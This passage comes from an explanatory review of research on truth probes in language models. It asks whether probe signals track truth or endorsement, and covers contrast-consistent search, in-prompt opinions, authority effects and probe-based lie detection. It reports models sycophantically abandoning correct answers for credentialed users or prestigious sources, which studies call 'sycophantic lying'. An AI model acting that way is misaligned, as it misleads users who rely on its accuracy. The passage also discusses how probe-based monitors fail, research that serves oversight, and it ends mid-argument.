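One result suggests that the signal responds to the individual claim rather than the reliability of its source, at least when the source's earlier errors concern other questions. Before some exam questions, Bao and colleagues showed the model five worked examples in which the last three answers were wrong. If the signal tracked the source's reliability, it should have dropped by the time the model reached the real question. But the probes separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as they did after five correct examples, and their probabilities were about as accurate.

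The same probes also transferred to judging whether a summary matched a news article. In this task, "true" means "supported by the article", which is a kind of endorsement. A probe trained on facts can evidently also detect support from a source. But the experiment included no articles that were themselves wrong, so it doesn't show whether the probe's output would match the facts or the article if the two disagreed.

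Contrast-consistent search, which replaces the labels with a test of logical consistency, did not help. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on their LLaMA model, accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, usually because the probe had learned to detect the word "not". They also point out that a more accurate probe could still be tracking what is commonly believed. The probabilities that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1, just like those of a statement and its negation, so a probe that tracked them would also pass the consistency test.

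### Claims about things that do not exist

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests how standard probes handle statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A program generated the names by imitating the spelling of real ones, and the researchers removed any they found in databases or web searches. Across 16 models, standard probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. A new probe with separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither" did better and transferred better between topics.

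The new probe's "true" and "false" directions were not opposites. By one measure, they spanned 1.93 independent directions, where a single shared axis would give 1. The paper concludes that models do not represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one scale. But the probe's training could produce much of this result. Besides separating true statements from false ones, each direction has to separate its own kind of statement from invented ones, so both can include a component for whether the model recognises the names, even if truth itself lies on one axis.

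The third signal also fits a consensus account. Nobody has an opinion about where Staakess is, so a signal for expert opinion should be neutral there too. The result does show that when a probe confidently labels a statement false, the model may only lack information about it. A lie detector that ignored this could misclassify a model's guess as a lie.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* to test how easily the boundary around true statements moves. They trained the three-way probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the statements about invented things as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many genuinely true statements it no longer classified as true.

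| Topic | Invented things relabelled as true | Well-known fiction relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Drug uses | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The 32.7 percent for word definitions amounts to nearly half of the true definitions that the first probe had accepted. The researchers describe this as instability in the model's beliefs, but only the probe had changed. The figures show how close statements about unknown things lie to true ones in activation space.

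The results for fiction are more informative about endorsement. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" agrees with every source on the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but relabelling such statements as true barely moved the probe's boundary between true and false. Models therefore seem to distinguish fictional claims from factual ones, which would be difficult using a signal that only recorded what texts assert. The distinctive style of fictional names may explain part of the separation.

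Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers directly, by placing 100 invented statements before a question about a true one. The models stopped calling 21 to 36 percent of the true statements true. Fictional statements had nearly as large an effect, at 18 to 26 percent. The comparison prompts had no preceding statements, so the test can't rule out that a long list of ordinary facts would also have changed some answers.

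### Fragility under rewording

A claim's spelling affects neither its truth nor experts' opinion of it. Haller and colleagues tested whether spelling affects truth signals in ten models. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, reordered the words in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. After each change they trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poor score meant that the signal had become harder to find. They also measured how unexpected the altered text was, using the average probability the model gave to each token.

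In Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on unaltered simple statements. The score fell steadily as typing errors and changes to punctuation and word order made the text more surprising. Translation lowered it sharply, even though the translated text was no more surprising than the original. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed one of the steepest declines. Scores fell about as fast on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of knowledge about the subject doesn't explain the pattern.

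This is a problem for any account on which the probe detects a stable judgement about a claim, whether about its truth or about the consensus on it. The signal may depend partly on how familiar the wording is. Alternatively, the model may represent the meaning of garbled sentences less accurately, and some of the translations may have been poor. A test of truth against consensus should use equally natural wording in both sets of statements, or a difference in familiarity could be mistaken for a difference in truth.

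One of the datasets in this study, TruthfulQA, contains questions about common misconceptions, so the true answer often differs from the popular one. Before any rewording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on this dataset, so the model's activations contain information that separates correct answers from popular mistakes. But the correct answers are also the ones experts give, and a probe trained on this dataset could succeed by learning to recognise misconceptions.

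### Where the labels come from

The labels in these studies come from several kinds of source.

| Statements | Source of the labels | Examples of studies |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | GeoNames, a geographical database | Marks and Tegmark; Poulis and colleagues |
| Facts about animals, elements, companies and science | Reference tables, and text from ChatGPT that people checked | Levinstein and Herrmann; Haller and colleagues |
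| Miscellaneous claims written by GPT-3 | Human labellers, keeping only claims on which they agreed | Marks and Tegmark |
| Drug uses | DrugBank, a pharmaceutical database, with two language models picking out the names of diseases | *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*; Dies and colleagues |
| Word definitions | WordsAPI, an online dictionary | *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*; Dies and colleagues |
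| Exam questions | The exam's answer key | Bao and colleagues; Haller and colleagues |
| Arithmetic and number comparisons | Calculation | Marks and Tegmark; Poulis and colleagues |

In every row except the last, "true" means in practice that a good source endorses the statement. For the claims written by GPT-3, the label records agreement between people.

Endorsement is also part of what makes many of these statements true. A Spanish word means "chair" because Spanish speakers use it that way. A drug is "indicated" for a disease when medical authorities recognise that use. Even which country a city is in can depend on recognition. Marks and Tegmark label "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as true, which is the position of most governments, although Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it. Experts can hardly all be wrong about what a word means, as they can be about how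 cholera spreads. Larger datasets of this kind would therefore contain few or no items on which endorsement and truth conflict, however carefully researchers checked them.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that if some labels are wrong, a probe for common belief could outperform a probe for truth. If 2 percent of the labels repeated popular errors, a perfect truth probe would score 98 percent and a perfect popular-belief probe 100 percent, so training would favour the popular-belief probe. One of the datasets includes the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which people often repeat although physiologists count more.

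Arithmetic is the exception, because its labels come from calculation and few sources will ever have stated that (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for such equations appear in later layers than those for simple facts, and that probes become less reliable as a statement requires more intermediate steps. This could mean that the direction found with simple facts depends on recalling what texts say, or equally that a model must finish a calculation before it can represent the result as true. Even with arithmetic, a probe could be detecting what a competent person would say, since anyone who did the calculation would accept the answer.

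Bao and colleagues concede that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. The experiments support the claim that models represent something about factual statements other than the probability of the text. This representation carries over between topics and, in the later layers of recent models, to negated statements. To find out whether a probe follows accepted belief or truth, researchers need to vary whether a statement is endorsed while keeping the facts the same. The simplest way is to state someone's opinion in the prompt.

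## Prompts that contain someone else's opinion

A prompt can contain an enthusiastic film review followed by the sentence "Alice thinks it is negative," so that Alice's answer differs from the right one. If researchers assign her opinions at random across thousands of reviews, a probe that follows Alice will be right only about half the time, which distinguishes it from a probe that follows the reviews. Researchers therefore don't need to find a subject on which real experts were wrong. Some of the first experiments of this kind tested contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels.

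### How contrast-consistent search works

The method needs yes/no questions but not their answers. A researcher runs a question such as "Are cats mammals?" through the model twice, once with "Yes" at the end and once with "No", and records the activations each time. One of the two texts must be right and the other wrong. A linear probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible across all the questions:

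loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second part, the confidence term, adds a penalty unless one of the outputs is near 0. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04, and outputs of 1 and 0 give 0.

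This formula doesn't use the correct answer. That was the method's main attraction, because labels from people can teach a probe people's mistakes. A probe could reach zero loss just by detecting whether a text ends in "Yes", so researchers first subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of every "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and rescale both groups. They still need some known answers to decide which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong.

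### Why the loss cannot pick out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. Suppose *h* is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and a probe has *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero whatever *h* stands for. The property could be "the correct answer is yes", "most doctors would answer yes" or "the question has an even number of letters".

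A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both of a trained probe's outputs with 1 minus their old values, on any chosen set of questions, reverses its answers to those questions. The consistency term stays the same, and so does the confidence term, provided it treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. So for any probe that tracks truth, another probe with the same loss tracks consensus instead.

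The theorems say only that such probes exist. A linear probe can find a property only if the activations already contain it in a suitable form, and Burns had hoped that few truth-like properties would qualify. Which of them training finds depends largely on how prominent each one is. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of a "Yes" text and its "No" partner along some direction, each with an average of zero after normalisation. The variance of the difference between them is

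Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*)

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from the middle, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Minimising the loss therefore favours whichever direction separates the paired texts most widely, and nothing guarantees that this direction is truth.

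### Probes that report Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues first showed this with words unrelated to the task. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" added to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Unsupervised probes then classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search identified which word had been added with 100 percent accuracy.

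They then replaced the random words with Alice's opinion. The prompt introduced her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, gave the review and her randomly assigned verdict, and asked the model for its own verdict. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods all found directions that matched Alice's verdict but failed to identify whether the review itself was positive or negative. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt insistently repeated Alice's opinion.

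The probes may not have detected anything as sophisticated as Alice's belief. Her sentence is the same in both texts of a pair, so it cannot separate them by itself. What differs is whether the last word matches hers:

| | Text ends in "positive" | Text ends in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice said positive** | Match | No match |
| **Alice said negative** | No match | Match |

A probe that only detects a match has low loss because its two outputs in each row are opposite and confident. It also always gives Alice's answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this explanation equally well.

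Their next experiment removed the repeated word. The task was to choose the topic of a short text. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, so a probe could give her answer only by using what the examples implied. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave her answer, and the others gave the right topic. The simpler methods mostly gave the right topic. But Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models, so the evidence that these probes pick up an unstated opinion is weak.

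Chinchilla's activations still contained the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues could see smaller clusters for the sentiment within the two large clusters for Alice's verdicts, and logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments. The problem was choosing a direction without labels. Laurito and colleagues tried to correct this by grouping similar pairs of texts and normalising each group separately, which removes differences between the groups. With random words in the prompts, this raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to about 0.77. They say their method does not address the harder problem of separating what a model knows from knowledge it simulates for someone else.

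### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers for one character. They fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets separately, producing 96 models. Each resulting model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a total only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62. He calls a review positive whenever it contains any word from a list of positive words, and negative otherwise.

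The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either. The two differ on Bob's prompts. The best probes still mostly gave the correct answer there, recovering 89 percent of the AUROC gap between following Bob and following the truth. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that followed Bob's answers would have had an AUROC of 0.53 on these, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, about 75 percent of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

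Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whether the prompt named Alice or Bob, while probes in later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as at its best layer, measured on prompts like its training data. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also failed to match the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts, as one would expect if the models also computed something like Bob's answer while answering for Alice.

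Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. This fits the experiments with Chinchilla, because an unsupervised method can find more things besides the right answer when the prompts mix speakers. Probes trained with labels on Alice's prompts avoid this problem, but researchers have to know which speaker to trust when they choose the training data.

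### A story character's belief

In Mallen and colleagues' models, each prompt had one speaker, and training had tied that speaker to a rule. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a character is mistaken for an ordinary reason. In one of them, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and labelled it twice, once for whether it was true and once for whether Noor would think so:

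| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| **Noor saw the swap** | True; Noor agrees | False; Noor disagrees |
| **Noor did not see it** | True; Noor disagrees | False; Noor agrees |

Across the four cells, whether a statement is true does not help predict whether Noor agrees with it. A probe also has to use information about what she saw.

The researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's individual attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Probes could decode the true state from many heads outside the first few layers. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate. Some heads carried both kinds of information. The model also used some of this information. Steering it towards "the character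 thinks so, but it is false" raised its accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered its accuracy on well-informed characters from 95 to 85 percent. Steering along the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect.

This is direct evidence that a model can represent a claim's truth separately from one person's opinion of it. However, "true" here means what the narrator says happened. The model has no other information about Noor's pitcher, and the stories contain no unreliable narrators. Zhu and colleagues trained each probe on labels for the view it was meant to read. They did not test whether an ordinary truth probe, trained on facts about cities or animals, would follow the narrator's account or the character's opinion in the same stories.

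### A professor's answer and a politician's leaning

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on prompts with misleading features. The methods included contrast-consistent search, a probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons, combinations of many probes, and methods that read the model's own answers. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given a certain answer, and chose at random which solution the sentence supported.

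The professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation lowered it by no more than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense by no more than 2. Laurito and colleagues' normalisation did not help much. The probes may still have been measuring the model's belief if the endorsement changed that belief. An 8-billion-parameter model that has to judge a solution without working through it may be quite unsure, and a professor's answer is then reasonable evidence. The professor was right only half the time in this dataset, but the model could not tell that from a single prompt.

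Deference explains less of the result in a second experiment, which used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. No speaker in the prompt had endorsed anything. The researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, but every method except some combinations of many probes produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Leaning and accuracy were unrelated in the data. The model may have had little information about the claims, in which case political leaning would have been the most prominent difference between them.

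Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A readout of truth or of consensus should give the opinions scores near the middle. Several methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones with an AUROC of more than 0.8, but all the methods that were not given correct labels for these tasks were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of text differ so much that some methods partly separated them by type.

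### Readings that change with the conversation

Premises in a prompt, as well as opinions, can move a truth probe's readings, as Schouten and colleagues found. On school science questions in Llama-2-7B, the average reading for an answer was 0.78 with supporting premises and 0.24 with contradicting ones, even though the probe had been trained on answers without premises. When the prompt labelled the same premises incorrect, the readings moved back to 0.59 and 0.41. But irrelevant facts, or even random characters, moved the readings about as much as the real premises did. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved these errors. Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that, in the later layers, the one with instruction training was more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflicted with its own assessment.

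Much larger changes can happen over a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the probe scored false answers higher than factual ones. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the situation called for, so they trained a new one that also had to identify the factual answers on opposite day.

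The new probe still reversed in ordinary conversations. The researchers replayed a dialogue in which the model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it praises the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each dialogue, the probe classified general facts roughly as before, but scored wrong answers higher than right ones on questions about the dialogue's topic. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. The chakra result is more informative because people disagree about whether a model is conscious, which makes the label "factual" harder to defend for the consciousness questions.

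The readings seemed to depend on the role the model was playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings alternated with whichever side was speaking. Science fiction on similar themes had a much weaker effect, although it also put false claims into the prompt. When the model reviewed the chakra conversation and criticised its own answers, the readings moved part of the way back. Changes were small in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma and larger in the bigger versions. Unlike Mallen and colleagues, Lampinen and colleagues found no middle layers that avoided the reversal, which appeared in every layer where the probe worked reliably. Directions from contrast-consistent search did even worse, often failing on general facts after a conversation.

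A user's follow-up message can change a probe's output. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then applied the same probe later in the dialogue. After the user insisted on a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on questions outside its training data fell from 0.848 to 0.649. When the user only asked the model to answer again and the model repeated an error, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on average. Tran concludes that the probe tracked whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was true. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B but did not hold on new questions in four other models.

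However, the probe's reading fell by about 0.35, as a truth signal should, when the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. The probe therefore did not simply rate whatever the model said as true. Tran also asked the model to judge whether its own answers were true. These judgements separated right from wrong answers as well after the persuasion (AUROC 0.862) as before it (0.852). The model usually assigned a low probability of being true to the wrong answers it had just adopted, so it still had the information that they were doubtful.

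### Separate records or the active view?

These experiments support two readings. The model may represent what a speaker thinks separately from what is true, or it may have a truth direction that follows whichever view it is currently answering from. Noor's story favours the first reading, and the argument between two copies favours the second.

The two are compatible if the model represents truth and the active view separately but a probe's direction mixes them. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences can mix truth with association in the same way. The active view is usually correct in neutral prompts, so a probe trained on them picks up both whether an answer is true and whether it fits the active view. When the two conflict, the stronger component determines the probe's output. In Mallen and colleagues' models, the stronger component would be truth in the middle layers and the active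 view in some of the later ones.

If this account is right, the truth should still be decodable when a probe has gone wrong, and it was in Mallen and colleagues' models. Even in the last layer, a new probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 when Bob was in the prompt and a wrong answer was about to follow, compared with 0.867 for Alice. Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments tracked a fixed direction, so the reversal does not show that the model had lost its original assessment of chakras. Their results do suggest there is more than one kind of active view. Training on opposite day should have removed the component for deliberately reversed answers, but the readings still reversed when the model took on a role.

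Even if a model represents the truth separately from what a speaker says, a lie detector benefits only if its probe reads that representation. The most reliable evidence comes from probes whose training data include false answers from several kinds of speaker and label every answer by whether it is true, though this training covers only the kinds of conflict between speakers and facts that its designers thought of.

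### Alice is not an authority

Alice, Bob and Noor have no reputation outside these experiments. The model's information about Alice's and Noor's opinions comes from the prompt, and Bob's mistakes come from a short period of fine-tuning. In each case the false view clearly belongs to one person, which makes it easier to separate from the facts.

A model learns expert consensus differently, from an enormous number of pretraining texts, most of which state it as fact without naming anyone. A textbook says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, without attributing this to physicists. A model can therefore keep Bob's mistakes out of its truth signal and still have the experts' mistakes in it. In nearly all these tests, the correct answer that a probe recovered was also the answer any competent person would have given.

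A model trained only on medical writing from before 1855 could be given a prompt in which Bob blames cholera on a comet. A probe unaffected by Bob's opinion would pass every test in this group, but it could still classify "cholera spreads through foul air" as true. The professor in the mathematics problems is closer to a real authority, since a model learns in training what professors are. But Canavan and colleagues did not compare the professor with a stranger who gave the same answer, so the professor's title may have had no effect.

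## Endorsements by experts and prestigious sources

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested whether a person's title matters by attributing the same answer to people of different ranks. They gave 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. After each question they added one line saying that a person with a certain title thinks the answer is, for example, B. The line gave no reasons. The titles covered four ranks in each subject, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

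Without a hint, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 0.543 on the medical exam questions in MedQA. The hints changed its accuracy as follows:

| Endorser | Endorser backs the right answer | Endorser backs a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −0.127 | −0.019 |
| Third-year medical student | −0.049 | −0.033 |
| Chief medical resident | +0.116 | −0.093 |
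| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 |

The model was also more confident when the physician endorsed a wrong answer than when it received no hint. Accuracy fell more when the first-year student endorsed the right answer than when the student endorsed a wrong one, so an endorsement from a low-ranking source may even make the model less likely to choose an answer.

Mammen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters directly after the prompt, so even models trained to reason before answering had no chance to do so. On the algebra questions, accuracy without a hint was only 0.18 to 0.36, and guessing among five options would give 0.20, so the models often had little knowledge that an expert's endorsement could override. Some comparisons with the no-hint baseline also look unreliable. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on MedQA rose by 0.181 when a first-year student backed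 a wrong answer, perhaps because the extra line changed how the model handled the request for a letter. Its accuracy fell by 0.063 when a physician backed the wrong answer. Comparisons between ranks avoid this problem because every prompt contains the extra line.

An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), found that a user's stated expertise had almost no effect. Models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average, and presenting the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percent in any model. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) attribute the difference from their own results to the wording. The earlier study used levels of skill instead of professional titles, often in a field unrelated to the question, and had users describe their own level.

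Other results fit the idea that what speakers say about themselves has little effect on models. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" barely changed a Qwen model's behaviour. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kumar and Chopra attributed wrong trivia answers to either a "verified source" or a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The verified source overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct answers in seven of eight models, and had a larger effect than the self-described expert in most models. Neither attribution increased wrong answers from the eighth model, Gemini-3.1-Pro.

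### A signal for how well a claim is supported

Kumar and Chopra also looked for a direction that corresponds to authority. They averaged a model's activations over prompts with no source (*μ*ₙ), prompts in which a verified source backs the correct answer (*μ*꜀) and prompts in which it backs a wrong one (*μ*𝓌), then calculated

authority direction = (*μ*꜀ − *μ*ₙ) + (*μ*𝓌 − *μ*ₙ)

The source is right in one half of this sum and wrong in the other, so differences between right and wrong answers should largely cancel, leaving the effect of an endorsement. This includes the effect of adding any endorsement at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the source's prestige.

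The researchers then found separate directions for verified sources and for users who claimed expertise. The two were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), but removing one had different effects from removing the other. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with wrong sources by 10.8 points and with wrong users by 41.6. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction marks the presence of an endorsement, while a small remainder marks who made it. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1-32B, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

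Language models may also use a shared signal to represent prestige and other kinds of support. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* estimated directions from authoritative wording, credible sources, cited evidence and statements of consensus in a simple task about colours. In both Qwen and Llama, steering along a direction estimated from one kind of cue also made the model follow the prompt more when the prompt contained a different kind. This suggests that the models have a general signal for how well a prompt supports a claim. A truth probe that picked up this signal could score a claim backed only by a prestigious name as highly as one backed by strong evidence.

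### News brands

The clearest evidence of a signal for source prestige comes from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. They measured the log-odds of "Yes" over "No", which are positive when "Yes" is more likely. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average ranged from +6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, which makes the odds of "Yes" about 55,000 times higher for the *Times*. The model's ordering of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, although with so few outlets the uncertainty is wide (0.26 to 1.00). A logo with no readable name produced a similar ordering.

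Liao and Cao also varied the articles. One version cited named people and public records, and another gave the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The outlet's brand affected the credibility answer 1.79 times as much as the sourcing did. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model answered based on the text, regardless of the brand. The researchers conclude that the model can assess the evidence but defers to the brand instead. However, their credibility question is about the outlet, so a sensible answer would depend largely on the outlet's reputation. This might also explain why an authority cited within the article had almost no effect in any of the seven models tested. The experiment doesn't show whether the brand changes the model's judgement of a particular claim.

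In the same study, a probe trained to separate the four reputable outlets from the other four was perfect at every layer, including the first, where it was probably just picking up the outlets' names rather than their prestige. Liao and Cao therefore trained a probe to predict the credibility score and tested it on outlets left out of its training. It worked best at layer 19, where it explained 79 percent of the variation in scores.

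### Users who doubt the experts

A user with no stated credentials can also push against expert consensus. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether this makes models present settled science as an open debate. Users who were neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical asked three open models about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution.

None of the models resorted to false balance. On climate change, strong scepticism from the user nearly tripled the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B used phrases asserting the consensus, from 0.066 to 0.185. The rate rose less in Qwen2.5-7B and hardly changed in Mistral-7B. However, Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, its statements of fact also weakened, although its corrections of myths became firmer.

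Linear probes separated neutral from strongly sceptical prompts perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but with only 72 percent accuracy in Mistral. Cheon infers that Mistral seemed robust because it hardly represented the user's scepticism. The reported uncertainty implies that the test used only about 50 examples, so this conclusion is tentative. The probes also measured the user's attitude, not whether the model treated the scientific claim as true. Since the scientific consensus is correct on all these claims, a model that restates them firmly could be following either the consensus or the truth.

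### Truth probes and users with credentials

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested ordinary truth probes on answers that a credentialed user had endorsed. They first trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
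| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. The researchers then turned to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They asked the model science questions from an exam set and recorded its answers as its "true belief". Next they asked the same questions with a short biography of the user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who stated a preferred answer. The model changed its answer to match the user's in 8.5 percent of cases, which Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They paired each change with a control that had the same question and biography:

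| | Model's first answer | User's answer | Model's final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed answer** | A | D | D | Lie |
| **Control** | A | A | A | Honest |

The model ends up agreeing with the expert in both rows, so a probe cannot separate them by detecting agreement alone. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55. Probes trained on these pairs had one above 0.95, and a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

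Ying and colleagues take the joint probe as evidence of a general truth direction. But its training data also included prompts telling the model to pretend to be dishonest, where the researchers labelled true statements as lies. To do well on both these prompts and ordinary facts, a probe has to score true statements high in one setting and low in the other, so it must use something besides truth, such as whether a statement is what the user expects. Steering a smaller model along a general direction of this kind also made its factual answers slightly worse.

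Assistant training seems to widen the gap. In Llama base models, which have only been pretrained, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on changed answers. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. These figures come from slightly different probe settings than the main experiment used, and Qwen models showed the same pattern only with these alternative settings.

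To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions using a weighted form of cosine similarity. For two probes with weights *a* and *b*, it is

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Here Σ describes how the activations vary in the test data. The weighting matters when some numbers in an activation vary much more than others. Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. A probe with weights (1, 10) and one with weights (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they look like opposites. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes differ only in their weight on the second number, which hardly varies, so they give real texts almost the same scores.

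Weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising given that the weighted measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on that kind of data classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate highly with that probe's scores should also do well.

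### Was the model lying or persuaded?

The AUROC of 0.55 is a failure of lie detection only if the changed answers were lies. Someone who hears a physics professor's answer and changes their mind is not lying when they repeat it. Ying and colleagues measured the model's belief before it had any information about the professor's answer. If that answer changed the model's belief, a probe that measures belief correctly should score the changed answers like the unchanged ones, giving an AUROC of about 0.5.

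A second version of the experiment narrows the possibilities. Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so every changed answer was false and every control answer was true. The candidates then make different predictions:

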